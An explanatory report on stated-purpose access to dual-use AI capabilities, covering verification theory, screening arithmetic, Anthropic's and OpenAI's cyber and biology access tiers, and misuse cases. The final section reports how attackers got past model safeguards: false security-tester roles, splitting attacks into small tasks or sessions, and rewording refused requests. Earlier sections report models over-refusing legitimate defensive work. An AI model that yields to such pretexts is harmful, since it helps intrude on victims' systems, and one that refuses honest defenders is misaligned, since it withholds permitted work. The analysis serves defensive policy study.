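# Stated-purpose access to dangerous AI capabilities: when the purpose becomes a pretext

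## What purpose-based access is, and when a stated purpose becomes a pretext

In purpose-based access, a person gives a reason for wanting something restricted, and a gatekeeper (the person or company that controls it) decides whether the reason is good enough. Pharmacies, banks, police databases and makers of synthetic DNA all work this way to some degree. AI companies now do too, because some of their models' abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them but also helps thieves break in. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore sort users into access tiers, which set the level of capability, or of reduced refusals, that each class of approved users may have.

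A stated purpose is the reason an applicant gives for wanting access. It is a pretext when the applicant gives it to get access but wants that access for a different reason. Any gatekeeper will meet a few such lies. The larger problem is drift, in which a stated purpose gradually becomes less useful for telling honest applicants from dishonest ones, until everyone gives the same reason and the gatekeeper accepts it from everyone.

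### The same words from a tester and a thief

Suppose someone asks a model to find weaknesses in a login page's code and write a short program proving that one of them can be exploited. A security tester hired by the site's owner needs this program to show the owner that the flaw is real and worth repairing first. A criminal who has obtained the code needs the same program and could word the request identically. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a simpler example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". The word "my" doesn't establish that the user owns the code, since anyone can type it.

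*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when they have little but the text of a request to go on. The study gave three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2 percent of them, and 30.5 percent of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the competition was sanctioned, compared with 11.6 percent of requests that mentioned neither. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove these statements, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

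The models are old and the figures are no guide to current ones, but the underlying difficulty remains. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had come to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them, since attackers make such claims too. The data can't establish whether the models were too suspicious, because they include no attackers. They show how refusals affected honest users, but not how many dishonest users would have been stopped. Anyone can type a claim of authorisation, so a model that accepts it will help attackers as well as honest users, and a model that distrusts it will refuse some people who truthfully say they are authorised.

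### Four things a gate can check

So the gatekeeper has to base the decision on more than the wording. The weakest addition is an attestation, the applicant's formal statement that something is true, which the gatekeeper accepts without independent proof. Verification means checking a claim against evidence the applicant does not control. A gatekeeper can ask for either one on four matters.

| Matter | Question about the security tester | Evidence outside the applicant's control |
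|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the person named on the form? | Government identity document, company register |
| Competence | Can this person do security work? | Employer, professional certificate, record of reported flaws |
| Authority over the target | Has the site's owner agreed to the test? | Confirmation from the owner |
| Purpose | Will the result go into repairing the site? | Indirect signs only |

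The most familiar version is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires banks to establish who a customer is and, in fuller forms, what the customer's business is for. Identity can be checked with documents, but purpose is harder to verify because it is what the applicant intends to do, and that may change the day after approval. A tester whose name, skills and contract are all real can still sell a flaw they find to someone else.

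Of the other three, authority is the closest substitute for purpose. An attacker can seldom get consent from the owner of the site they plan to attack, so a gatekeeper who checks with the owner can screen out many malicious requests without having to guess anyone's intentions. But this works only where there is an owner to ask. Much useful security research concerns free software that thousands of companies have built into their products, and researchers don't need anyone's permission to examine it.

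Computer scientists met this problem two decades ago, when they tried to build databases that would release personal information only for permitted reasons. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) attached a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones to each item of data, with prohibitions overriding permissions. Employees stated a purpose with each request, and the system checked whether their role entitled them to it. A member of the marketing team could read addresses by stating marketing as the purpose, but the system could not check whether that was the employee's actual purpose.

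A physician may open a patient's file once for treatment and another time for research, in the same role and with the same click. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, 2009) proposes inferring the purpose from the surrounding tasks. If the physician opens the file between reception and prescription, as part of the hospital's set workflow for treatment, then the purpose is treatment. This is sensible for an organisation that designs its own procedures and can see all of them, but an AI company sees only the part of a customer's work that passes through its model.

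An auditor who sees only what someone did can never be sure that the stated purpose was the real one, but can sometimes rule it out. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives the example of a hospital physician who sends a patient's record, with an X-ray, to a private practice that the physician also owns. The physician gives diagnosis as the reason, but profit would explain the same act. If the physician had sent the record before taking the X-ray, diagnosis could not have been the reason, because the practice works only on X-rays and could have done nothing with the record.

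Their formal version treats the physician as a planner. The auditor lists the possible states of affairs, the actions open to the physician in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and a score for how well the action serves treatment. (Mathematicians call such a model a Markov decision process.) The value of following a plan σ from a state q is then

V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)

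Here σ(q) is the action that the plan prescribes in state q, r is the score for that action, t is the chance of reaching the next state q′, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The auditor finds the plans with the highest value, discards those with steps that contribute nothing, and checks whether any remaining plan includes the physician's act. If none does, the physician did not act for treatment. If one does, the auditor knows only that the physician may have acted for treatment.

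The method needs a faithful model of the work and a physician who plans rationally, and Tschantz and colleagues concede that it runs into trouble when a person pursues several purposes at once. But the finding that behaviour can refute a stated purpose and not prove one does not depend on the mathematics. It gives gatekeepers a strong reason to invest in post-approval monitoring, which checks what approved users do against the purpose they gave. For example, a tester with permission to examine an online shop refutes the stated purpose by asking for a way into a hospital's payroll. But a tester who finds a flaw in the shop and secretly sells it may have sent the model only requests that an honest tester would also have sent.

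### The proposals for AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, combines most of these pieces for AI models. The developer first writes a policy on which uses justify access to a dual-use capability. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use for review, much as universities make researchers submit plans for dangerous experiments. The developer also vets applicants by checking an identity document, terrorist lists and their past queries. After approval, it checks that the user's queries over time fit the stated purpose, and it penalises attempts to evade the checks. Banking has a precedent for these penalties. Customers used to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and the splitting itself became a criminal offence.

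The warning signs that Shah and colleagues list also come from finance and include connections from sanctioned countries, sudden jumps in use and changes in account ownership. These signs are good evidence of diversion, the passing of approved access or goods to someone whom nobody approved, but poor evidence of a false purpose, since a dishonest user can work from a respectable address at a steady pace. The paper describes access control in AI as an emerging area and reports no trial of the scheme.

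*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a narrower plan. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies and has broken that plan into innocent-looking pieces. Because users can easily fabricate any context they type in, the system would sort the model's outputs into risk categories and require a credential for each, such as an identity check for moderately sensitive laboratory methods or a biosafety certificate for the viral proteins. It would refuse to answer users who lack the required credential.

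Wybitul's best argument is that credentials need not make honest users worse off. If a developer asks for them only where the model would otherwise have refused, a user who ignores the offer loses nothing. Wybitul acknowledges that this argument does not cover questions that models now answer freely. Requiring credentials for those would take honest users' time and reduce their privacy, and it might shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate. The paper defines the dilemma by who is asking and why, but its credentials establish only who is asking. A certified virologist with bad intentions would still qualify. That may be acceptable, given how few such people there are, but it means the scheme checks identity and competence and only infers purpose from them.

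Differential access, a strategy policy researchers developed for cybersecurity in 2025, starts with the people who need protecting. A developer grades how dangerous a model's abilities are, then decides whether to promote access widely, manage it for selected groups, or deny it by default to all but a few. Selection depends on how safely an organisation can handle the capability and how many others rely on its security, so the maker of a phone's operating system comes before a small firm. The applicant's purpose is a supporting detail at the higher levels. It carries more weight under a provision that lets a developer grant access for a single job, such as finding and repairing the flaws in one named program, and end it when the job is done. A narrower purpose gives a monitor more chances to catch a pretext, because more behaviour falls outside it. But defenders have reason to resist monitoring,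 because their queries may contain clients' secrets.

In September 2026 a further proposal reversed the usual role of purpose. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with anonymous use acceptable in the lowest and full identification and logging in the highest. Four indicators each point to a tier: capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field in which the system works (D), and declared usage together with safety record (S). The system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

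T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Declared usage can therefore move a system into a stricter tier but never into a looser one. A developer who offers a frontier-grade model "for education" must still follow the rules for that tier, and so gains nothing from a false declaration. This rule covers only developers' claims about what a system is for, which Toh and Jain want regulators or an independent body to audit. It does not stop users from giving false purposes. The top tier is open to "vetted organizations and purposes", but the vetting is left to institutions that in many countries do not yet exist. Toh and Jain acknowledge that dependence, and also that restricting frontier systems concentrates power in fewer hands.

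These plans can make access harder to get for dishonest applicants than for honest ones, and we can quantify the difference. But none of them can establish, when someone applies, whether the stated purpose is true.

### Pass rates

Let p be the share of applicants who are malicious. Let b be the rate at which malicious applicants pass the gate and g the rate at which honest ones do. Among the people whom the gatekeeper approves, the malicious share is

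pb / (pb + (1 − p)g)

In this example, 10,000 people apply for access, 1 percent of them intend harm, and the screening process approves 95 percent of the honest applicants. All the figures here and in the calculations below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Malicious applicants who pass (b) | Malicious people approved | Honest people approved | Malicious share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
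| 95% | 95 | 9,405 | 1.00% |
| 60% | 60 | 9,405 | 0.63% |
| 10% | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% |

In the top row, the gatekeeper has turned away 500 people, 495 of them honest, and the malicious share is the same in the approved group as in the rejected group. This is the end point of drift, which can be measured by comparing b with g. A stated purpose is informative to the extent that b is lower than g, and it drifts as b rises towards g. But b can also exceed g. If honest applicants fill in forms carelessly and dishonest ones get coaching, the gate might pass 80 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second. The malicious share would then rise to about 1.2 percent, and the gatekeeper would do better with no gate.

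Even the very good gate in the bottom row lets in ten malicious people. Whether that is tolerable depends on what each of them can do with the access. Ten hardly matters for a mild drug, but even one may be too many for a method of making a pathogen more contagious. A gatekeeper who reports only the 0.11 percent share therefore omits the more important figure, which is the number of malicious people let in.

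Repeat applications and diversion can undermine even that result. The rate b is per person, and a person can apply more than once. Someone with a 10 percent chance at each attempt has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, which is worse than the middle row. Screening is therefore much weaker than any single decision suggests when a gatekeeper keeps no record of refusals, or when many gatekeepers don't share their records. Diversion happens when honest users hand their access to someone dangerous. If 1 percent of the 9,405 honest users did this, it would add 94 malicious users to the ten who lied their way in, and better judgment of applications would not keep them out.

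### When a lie pays

The share p is not fixed either, because it depends on how many people find the lie worth telling. The usual way to reason about this goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which applied economics to law-breaking. A would-be offender weighs the gain against the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. For a false statement of purpose there is also the cost of making the claim, in fees, paperwork or forged documents. Lying pays when

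gain > cost of the claim + chance of detection × penalty

Suppose that access is worth 5,000 dollars to the liar, making the false claim costs 100, and the penalty for being caught is 50,000. At a 1 percent chance of detection, the lie costs 100 + 500 = 600 dollars on average, far less than the access is worth. At 10 percent, it costs 100 + 5,000 = 5,100 dollars, slightly more than the access is worth. The break-even point is 9.8 percent, so a gatekeeper in this example needs to catch only about one liar in ten to make lying unprofitable.

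The penalty matters most in that sum, and it is the hardest term for an online service to supply. Often the worst the service can do on its own is close the account. If losing the account costs the liar 500 dollars, even certain detection brings the total to only 600, and lying is still profitable. Checking identity documents doesn't reveal a person's intentions, but a verified name makes it possible to impose penalties beyond the account, through an employer, a licensing board or a court. Wybitul expects simple identity checks to be useful mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators afterwards.

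A stricter gatekeeper also deters lying, because a liar who is refused gains nothing. With a 10 percent chance of passing, the expected gain in the example falls from 5,000 dollars to 500. That is less than the expected cost of the lie, which is 600 dollars even with a 1 percent chance of detection, provided that refused liars are as likely to be punished as successful ones. All of this assumes a liar who weighs the risks and has something to lose. It does not apply to an intelligence service using a stolen identity, or to a person who wants to do harm whatever the consequences.

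Not everyone who lies about their purpose means harm. A hobbyist taking apart an old router at home may claim a job in security to avoid refusals. A patient who reports back pain to one of the high-volume clinicians who certify people for medical cannabis may just like cannabis. Both stated purposes are pretexts, but the damage they do may be slight. Comparisons between gates must therefore use the same definition of p, either the share of applicants whose stated purpose is false or the share who intend harm. A system in which a third of the claims are false can be safer than one in which one in ten thousand is, if the false claims are for a mild drug in the first system and a pathogen in the second. Harmless liars still make it easier for harmful ones to get access, because a gatekeeper who hears the same false reason repeatedly and sees no harm result has little cause to look harder at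 the next person who gives it.

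## How Anthropic and OpenAI grant access for security and biology work

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone who pays can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and only vetted security teams and life scientists may use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse approved customers less often, and OpenAI lets some of those customers use specialised cyber models that are unavailable to others. At both companies, professionals whose honest work sets off the safeguards have to apply for access and explain how they will use it.

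### Honest work that the safeguards block

Anthropic's safeguards use classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests. When one flags a request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifier has little information beyond the text, much like the older models that refused student defenders in the study by Campbell and colleagues. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a red teamer's account of running into new blocks in April 2026 while using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Red teamers attack an organisation's systems with its consent in order to test them. The paper reports that such agents greatly speed up this work, so an honest tester who is blocked has to return to slower methods.

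Biologists had the same trouble from June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and security. Anthropic said at the time that the safeguards stepped in wrongly in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, as quoted in IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). That average includes users who never ask about biology, so the rate for a virologist may be much higher.

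In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks then fell by about 85 percent in testing. If the requests that now get through are all harmless, at least that share of the earlier biology fallbacks were mistakes. According to IntuitionLabs, fallbacks of all kinds fell by roughly 67 percent on Claude's chat site, 17 percent in Claude Code and 7 percent on the developer platform. Programmers probably gained less because more of their fallbacks came from security requests, which the update did not address.

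The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, as did some low-risk questions that fell within a safety margin. Anthropic says it does this because bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. Its classifiers don't catch all of those requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the safeguards refused 94.2 percent of the hazardous prompts in its benchmark, according to IntuitionLabs.

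The strongest argument for an access programme is that it gives the company information the request doesn't contain. If Anthropic knows that a question comes from a vaccine laboratory, it can loosen the safeguards for that laboratory and leave them in place for everyone else.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

At first Anthropic picked the users itself. In 2025 it was exempting a few users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. It selected users on a larger scale for Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. The project gave an early Mythos model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and in June to 150 more in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more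 organizations* (2026). IDM reported that each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

Anthropic hardly needs to ask what Microsoft has to protect before inviting it, but it can't know this about every hospital security team or freelance tester. Those teams and testers apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which also dates from April and at first offered a single level of access on models weaker than Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic split the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them.

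| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, now longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

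Suppose the security tester who wanted a program to prove a flaw in a login page works alone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page as it stood in early December, admits individuals only to Defense Access. The tester presents an original passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and then describes the security work. The tester also attests to using multi-factor authentication (a second proof at login besides the password) and to replacing API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days.

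Anthropic does not require testers to have a certificate, a client or the owner's consent for Defense Access, though links that it can check independently speed up the review. It relies on the tester's description of the purpose. In return, the tester gets only part of what an attacker would want. The tier covers validating flaws but not developing exploits, and a program that proves a flaw can be exploited is hard to place in either category.

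If the tester works for a testing firm, the firm can apply for Red Team Access. It needs only one document in its own name, showing an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of security response teams, the right to assign numbers in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, have two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's own red team must prove that the company has a security programme and that the team can do the work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

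Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up in a public register and warns that it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Checking a register verifies an applicant's skill and standing, but some proofs are much easier to get than others. A firm has to satisfy an outside assessor to get an accreditation, whereas it can get a CVE credit by reporting one flaw, and Anthropic's public models already help people look for flaws in source code. A criminal front company could therefore earn a real credit in order to apply. The credit would show that its staff can find flaws, which good attackers can also do.

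Approval for a tier covers work on the firm's own systems and independent bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A testing firm works on other companies' systems, so it needs a further approval for each service it sells. For each approval, the firm explains who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Customers may get finished reports reviewed by the firm's staff, but they may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This limits diversion because customers have no access to the model that they could use for another purpose.

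Anthropic applies the same idea in Claude Security, a product that runs Mythos over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The company argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can steer it. The customer's purpose matters much less when the form of the output is fixed in advance, but it still matters somewhat, because an attacker would also want a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used free software. Anthropic describes the tool as scanning "code you own", but a customer could easily claim to own code that they don't.

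The top tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and say exactly what they cannot do with Red Team Access, the lower tier. Asking about these limits is better than asking a general question about purpose, because a reviewer can compare the answer with what the lower tier blocks. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) moves members of Project Glasswing into the top tier without a new approval for current models.

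The two upper tiers also require an organisation to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces a few of the rules. If a Red Team customer that uses the developer console goes over 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. From 15 December, Defense Access customers must stop using long-lived API keys and adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. These rules make approved access harder to steal, but a dishonest customer can comply with all of them.

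Under the October version, Anthropic might refuse an organisation if its main business wasn't defensive work or if Anthropic couldn't confirm its identity. The company also considered whether someone could divert the capability or a government could compel access to it, and it was more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version omits these grounds for refusal and lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Repeated attempts are less dangerous than they would be in a system that kept no record of them, because each application is tied to a verified person or company. After approval, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In every tier it prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and "any request with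 stated malicious intent", though this last rule will catch only attackers who disclose their intent.

### OpenAI's path to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex, as The Machine Herald (2026) reported. By June, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards to everyone and with looser ones to verified defenders. It also offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and controlled research into flaws.

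Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and its planned defensive work, and to supply information for verification. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. In a company, any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Anthropic lists the proofs it accepts, but OpenAI's help page does not, which makes it harder for both honest and dishonest applicants to prepare.

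Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models. It does so on GPT-6 Astra only if the user's organisation also has Red, and it makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in November. A freelance defender with Blue approval therefore uses OpenAI's newest models under the same safeguards as the general public. Anthropic is more generous to individuals, since Defense Access lets them use Mythos 5.2 once they are verified.

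Red makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber but not for GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval. OpenAI verifies that an organisation has the required security setup before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. API requests must come from an approved list of internet addresses, so someone who stole only an API key could not use it from any other address.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, users then have to turn on a switch that is off by default, and until they do, their requests get the standard refusals. The switch keeps approved employees from using the reduced safeguards by accident during ordinary work, but it doesn't stop someone who got approved under a pretext.

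OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak, building it into products for others or letting outsiders use it. Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent or beyond what the system's owner allowed. The terms cover both the customer's purpose and their authority to test, but the help page mentions no check with the owner. A customer who lies about having permission breaks the contract, and OpenAI has to detect the lie from what the customer does.

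### What a biologist has to show

Approval for security work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards, and both companies run separate programmes for life scientists. OpenAI publishes much more than Anthropic about what it wants from these scientists.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations, with a contract attached. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable tie to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission. The applicant also agrees to supply further documents whenever OpenAI asks, before or after approval. An approved organisation may use the access only for the work described in its application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI takes separate applications for GPT-Rosalind, its model for advanced life-science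 research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a smaller scheme in which models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects after OpenAI reviews the institution's biosafety and security. The models still block help with weapons under this scheme.

Comparing an applicant's stated purpose with their institution's mission is a modest check, but it uses evidence that the applicant can't easily make up. For example, a question about viral surface proteins is more plausible from a vaccine institute than from an advertising agency. The check can't distinguish honest from dishonest scientists at the same institute, and OpenAI largely leaves that problem to the institute. In its contract, OpenAI asks customers to warrant that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders (such as regular reviews of who has access) and a named person who oversees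 use of the programme. Customers must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

False information on the form is a material breach of contract. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. An institution could therefore lose money and its reputation as well as its account, which gives it a reason to watch its own staff. The same risk gives it a reason not to report minor incidents, although the 24-hour rule depends on its willingness to report.

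Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* still directed biologists and chemists to the weaker Opus models, though the company had already enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. In early September, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and life-science companies, described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only, with no detailed public criteria. By November, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply, but its page on Mythos 5.2 doesn't list what they must show to pass vetting.

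### What the companies verify and what they take on trust

The table sorts the published requirements by how each company checks them. "Verified" means before approval, and "monitored" means afterwards.

| Requirement | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Skill or standing | Attested for Defense, verified for Red Team | Attested, with proof on request | Verified tie to an institution |
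| Stated purpose | Attested | Attested | Attested, then compared with the institution's mission |
| Permission to test the target | Attested for Red Team, verified for Specialized | Attested | Does not apply |
| Security controls | Attested, with some monitored by software | Verified for GPT-6 Cyber | Attested |
| Keeping outsiders from using the access | Attested, with user numbers monitored in the upper tiers | Attested | Attested, with a duty to report breaches |
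| Use that stays within the approval | Monitored | Monitored through remaining safeguards | Monitored partly through the customer's own reports |

Applicants attest to their purpose in all three programmes, as one would expect. They mostly attest to their permission to attack a system too, which is more surprising because the system's owner could confirm it. This hardly matters for a company's own red team. The company owns most of what the team attacks, so verifying the company mostly establishes permission. It matters for testing firms, whose targets change with every contract. Anthropic may look at one old contract from a small firm, but that contract doesn't cover the systems the firm will attack next month.

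The companies therefore depend heavily on monitoring, which requires data. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the Cyber Verification Program normally requires that people be able to review what the automated systems flag. But organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it in the programme. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review, Anthropic admits only organisations with this exemption. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That would address the defenders' worry about clients' secrets, if the checks are as good as those Anthropic runs on its own copies.

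Outsiders can't tell how well any of these checks separates honest applicants from dishonest ones. Anthropic's help page for the Cyber Verification Program, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak and OpenAI's biology form don't give the number of applicants, approvals, refusals or revocations. The sizes of the two Glasswing groups are public, but Anthropic picked those members, so the sizes don't show what share of applicants get approved. The most useful missing figure would be the number of revocations for false purposes, because it would set a minimum for how many liars got in. A low number, though, could mean either few liars or weak monitoring.

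### Delay, exclusion and discretion

In October Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By December its target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but it was missing the Red Team target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that tier while they wait, so a hospital dealing with a break-in doesn't have to wait weeks for help. The delay mainly affects testing firms, which need Red Team Access and then wait about another week for approval to serve clients.

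Individuals have a stronger complaint, because neither company lets them apply for its offensive tier, however skilled they are. Under Anthropic's published criteria, a registered one-person firm with a recent CVE credit appears to have the proof it needs to apply, while an equally good researcher without a company can't. The difference is a business registration, which is a nuisance for a hobbyist but costs a determined criminal little. The better argument for the rule is that a company has staff, contracts and assets that a court can reach, but that is less true of a one-person firm.

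The companies also have wide discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, in a field where advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure. Each company sets the refusals and the terms of exemption, and sells access to those who qualify. Wybitul's argument that credentials leave honest users no worse off holds only if the refusals would have been the same without the programme. But a company that can offer vetted access has less reason to reduce refusals for everyone else. Some discretion is hard to avoid, because attackers would study a complete rulebook closely. But a defender who is refused without a specific reason can't tell whether to send better evidence or give up.

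Applicants outside the United States face a further obstacle. In mid-2026 a US export ban made Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. Glasswing had expanded to more than fifteen countries by the time the government lifted the ban, but access returned only for approved US organisations, as ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. For the top tier, a European grid operator would have to go through a review involving the US government and explain which attacks on its own grid it wants to rehearse. Some operators will not want to do that, even if their stated purpose is genuine.

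## False purposes and resold accounts at AI companies

The false purposes that Anthropic has reported came from people with ordinary accounts. They had not applied to an access programme, so they either lied to the model or gave no purpose. There is much less evidence about approved accounts, and most of it comes from advertisements on criminal forums.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) counts roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences,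 and they split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while the operators picked the targets and approved the main steps.

Nobody checked the operators' claims about their employer, their authority over the targets or their purpose. A call to any one of the targets would have exposed them as false. The group gave itself away by the scale of its activity, which was sustained and peaked at several operations a second. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing and banning accounts. By the time monitoring showed that the stated purpose was false, some of the intrusions had succeeded, and a slower group with a single target might have gone undetected for longer.

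Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's help. But in Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders, requests that claimed authorisation were refused more often. The two findings are hard to compare because Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, or whether it would have done the same small tasks without the role-play.

Splitting up the work may have mattered more than the false job title. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an Iranian spyware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work across smaller sessions. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to send the same tasks whole and in pieces, each with and without a false job title, and count the refusals in all four groups.

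Some criminals think that claiming to be a security professional no longer works. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a security company's review of criminal forums, describes users complaining that they had to present themselves as certified security specialists working in a lab. One user replied that OpenAI's GPT models had been "unusable for a long time now" because of their restrictions. Forum complaints are weak evidence of how often models refuse. But if models now discount the claim, they also discount it from honest testers, who then have to prove who they are through an access programme.

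### False employers, and users who gave no reason

Anthropic's September report covers roughly forty operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so the report can't be used to estimate what share of misuse involves a false purpose. It is still useful for seeing what kinds of lies people told in these cases, and how often they didn't need to lie.

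In the clearest case of a false employer, a user in China claimed to be a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic believes the user was connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer and was preparing a proposal for the Chinese navy. With Claude's help, the user wrote more than 200 pages on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Anthropic forbids weapons design for any customer, so the claim could not have made the work permissible, but it may have made the requests look less suspicious to Claude. Checking the company's registration would probably have exposed the false claim.

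In another case, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build what it presented as a tool against disinformation and cyber threats. According to Anthropic, the tool ran about a thousand fake social media accounts and was aimed at voters in Malaysia. When Claude refused parts of the work, the user proposed milder wording and kept building the same tool. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write pretexts meant for other people. The manager was seeking German magnetometers through a Chinese distributor and said they were for civilian biomedical work. In briefings to a superior, also written with Claude, the manager openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

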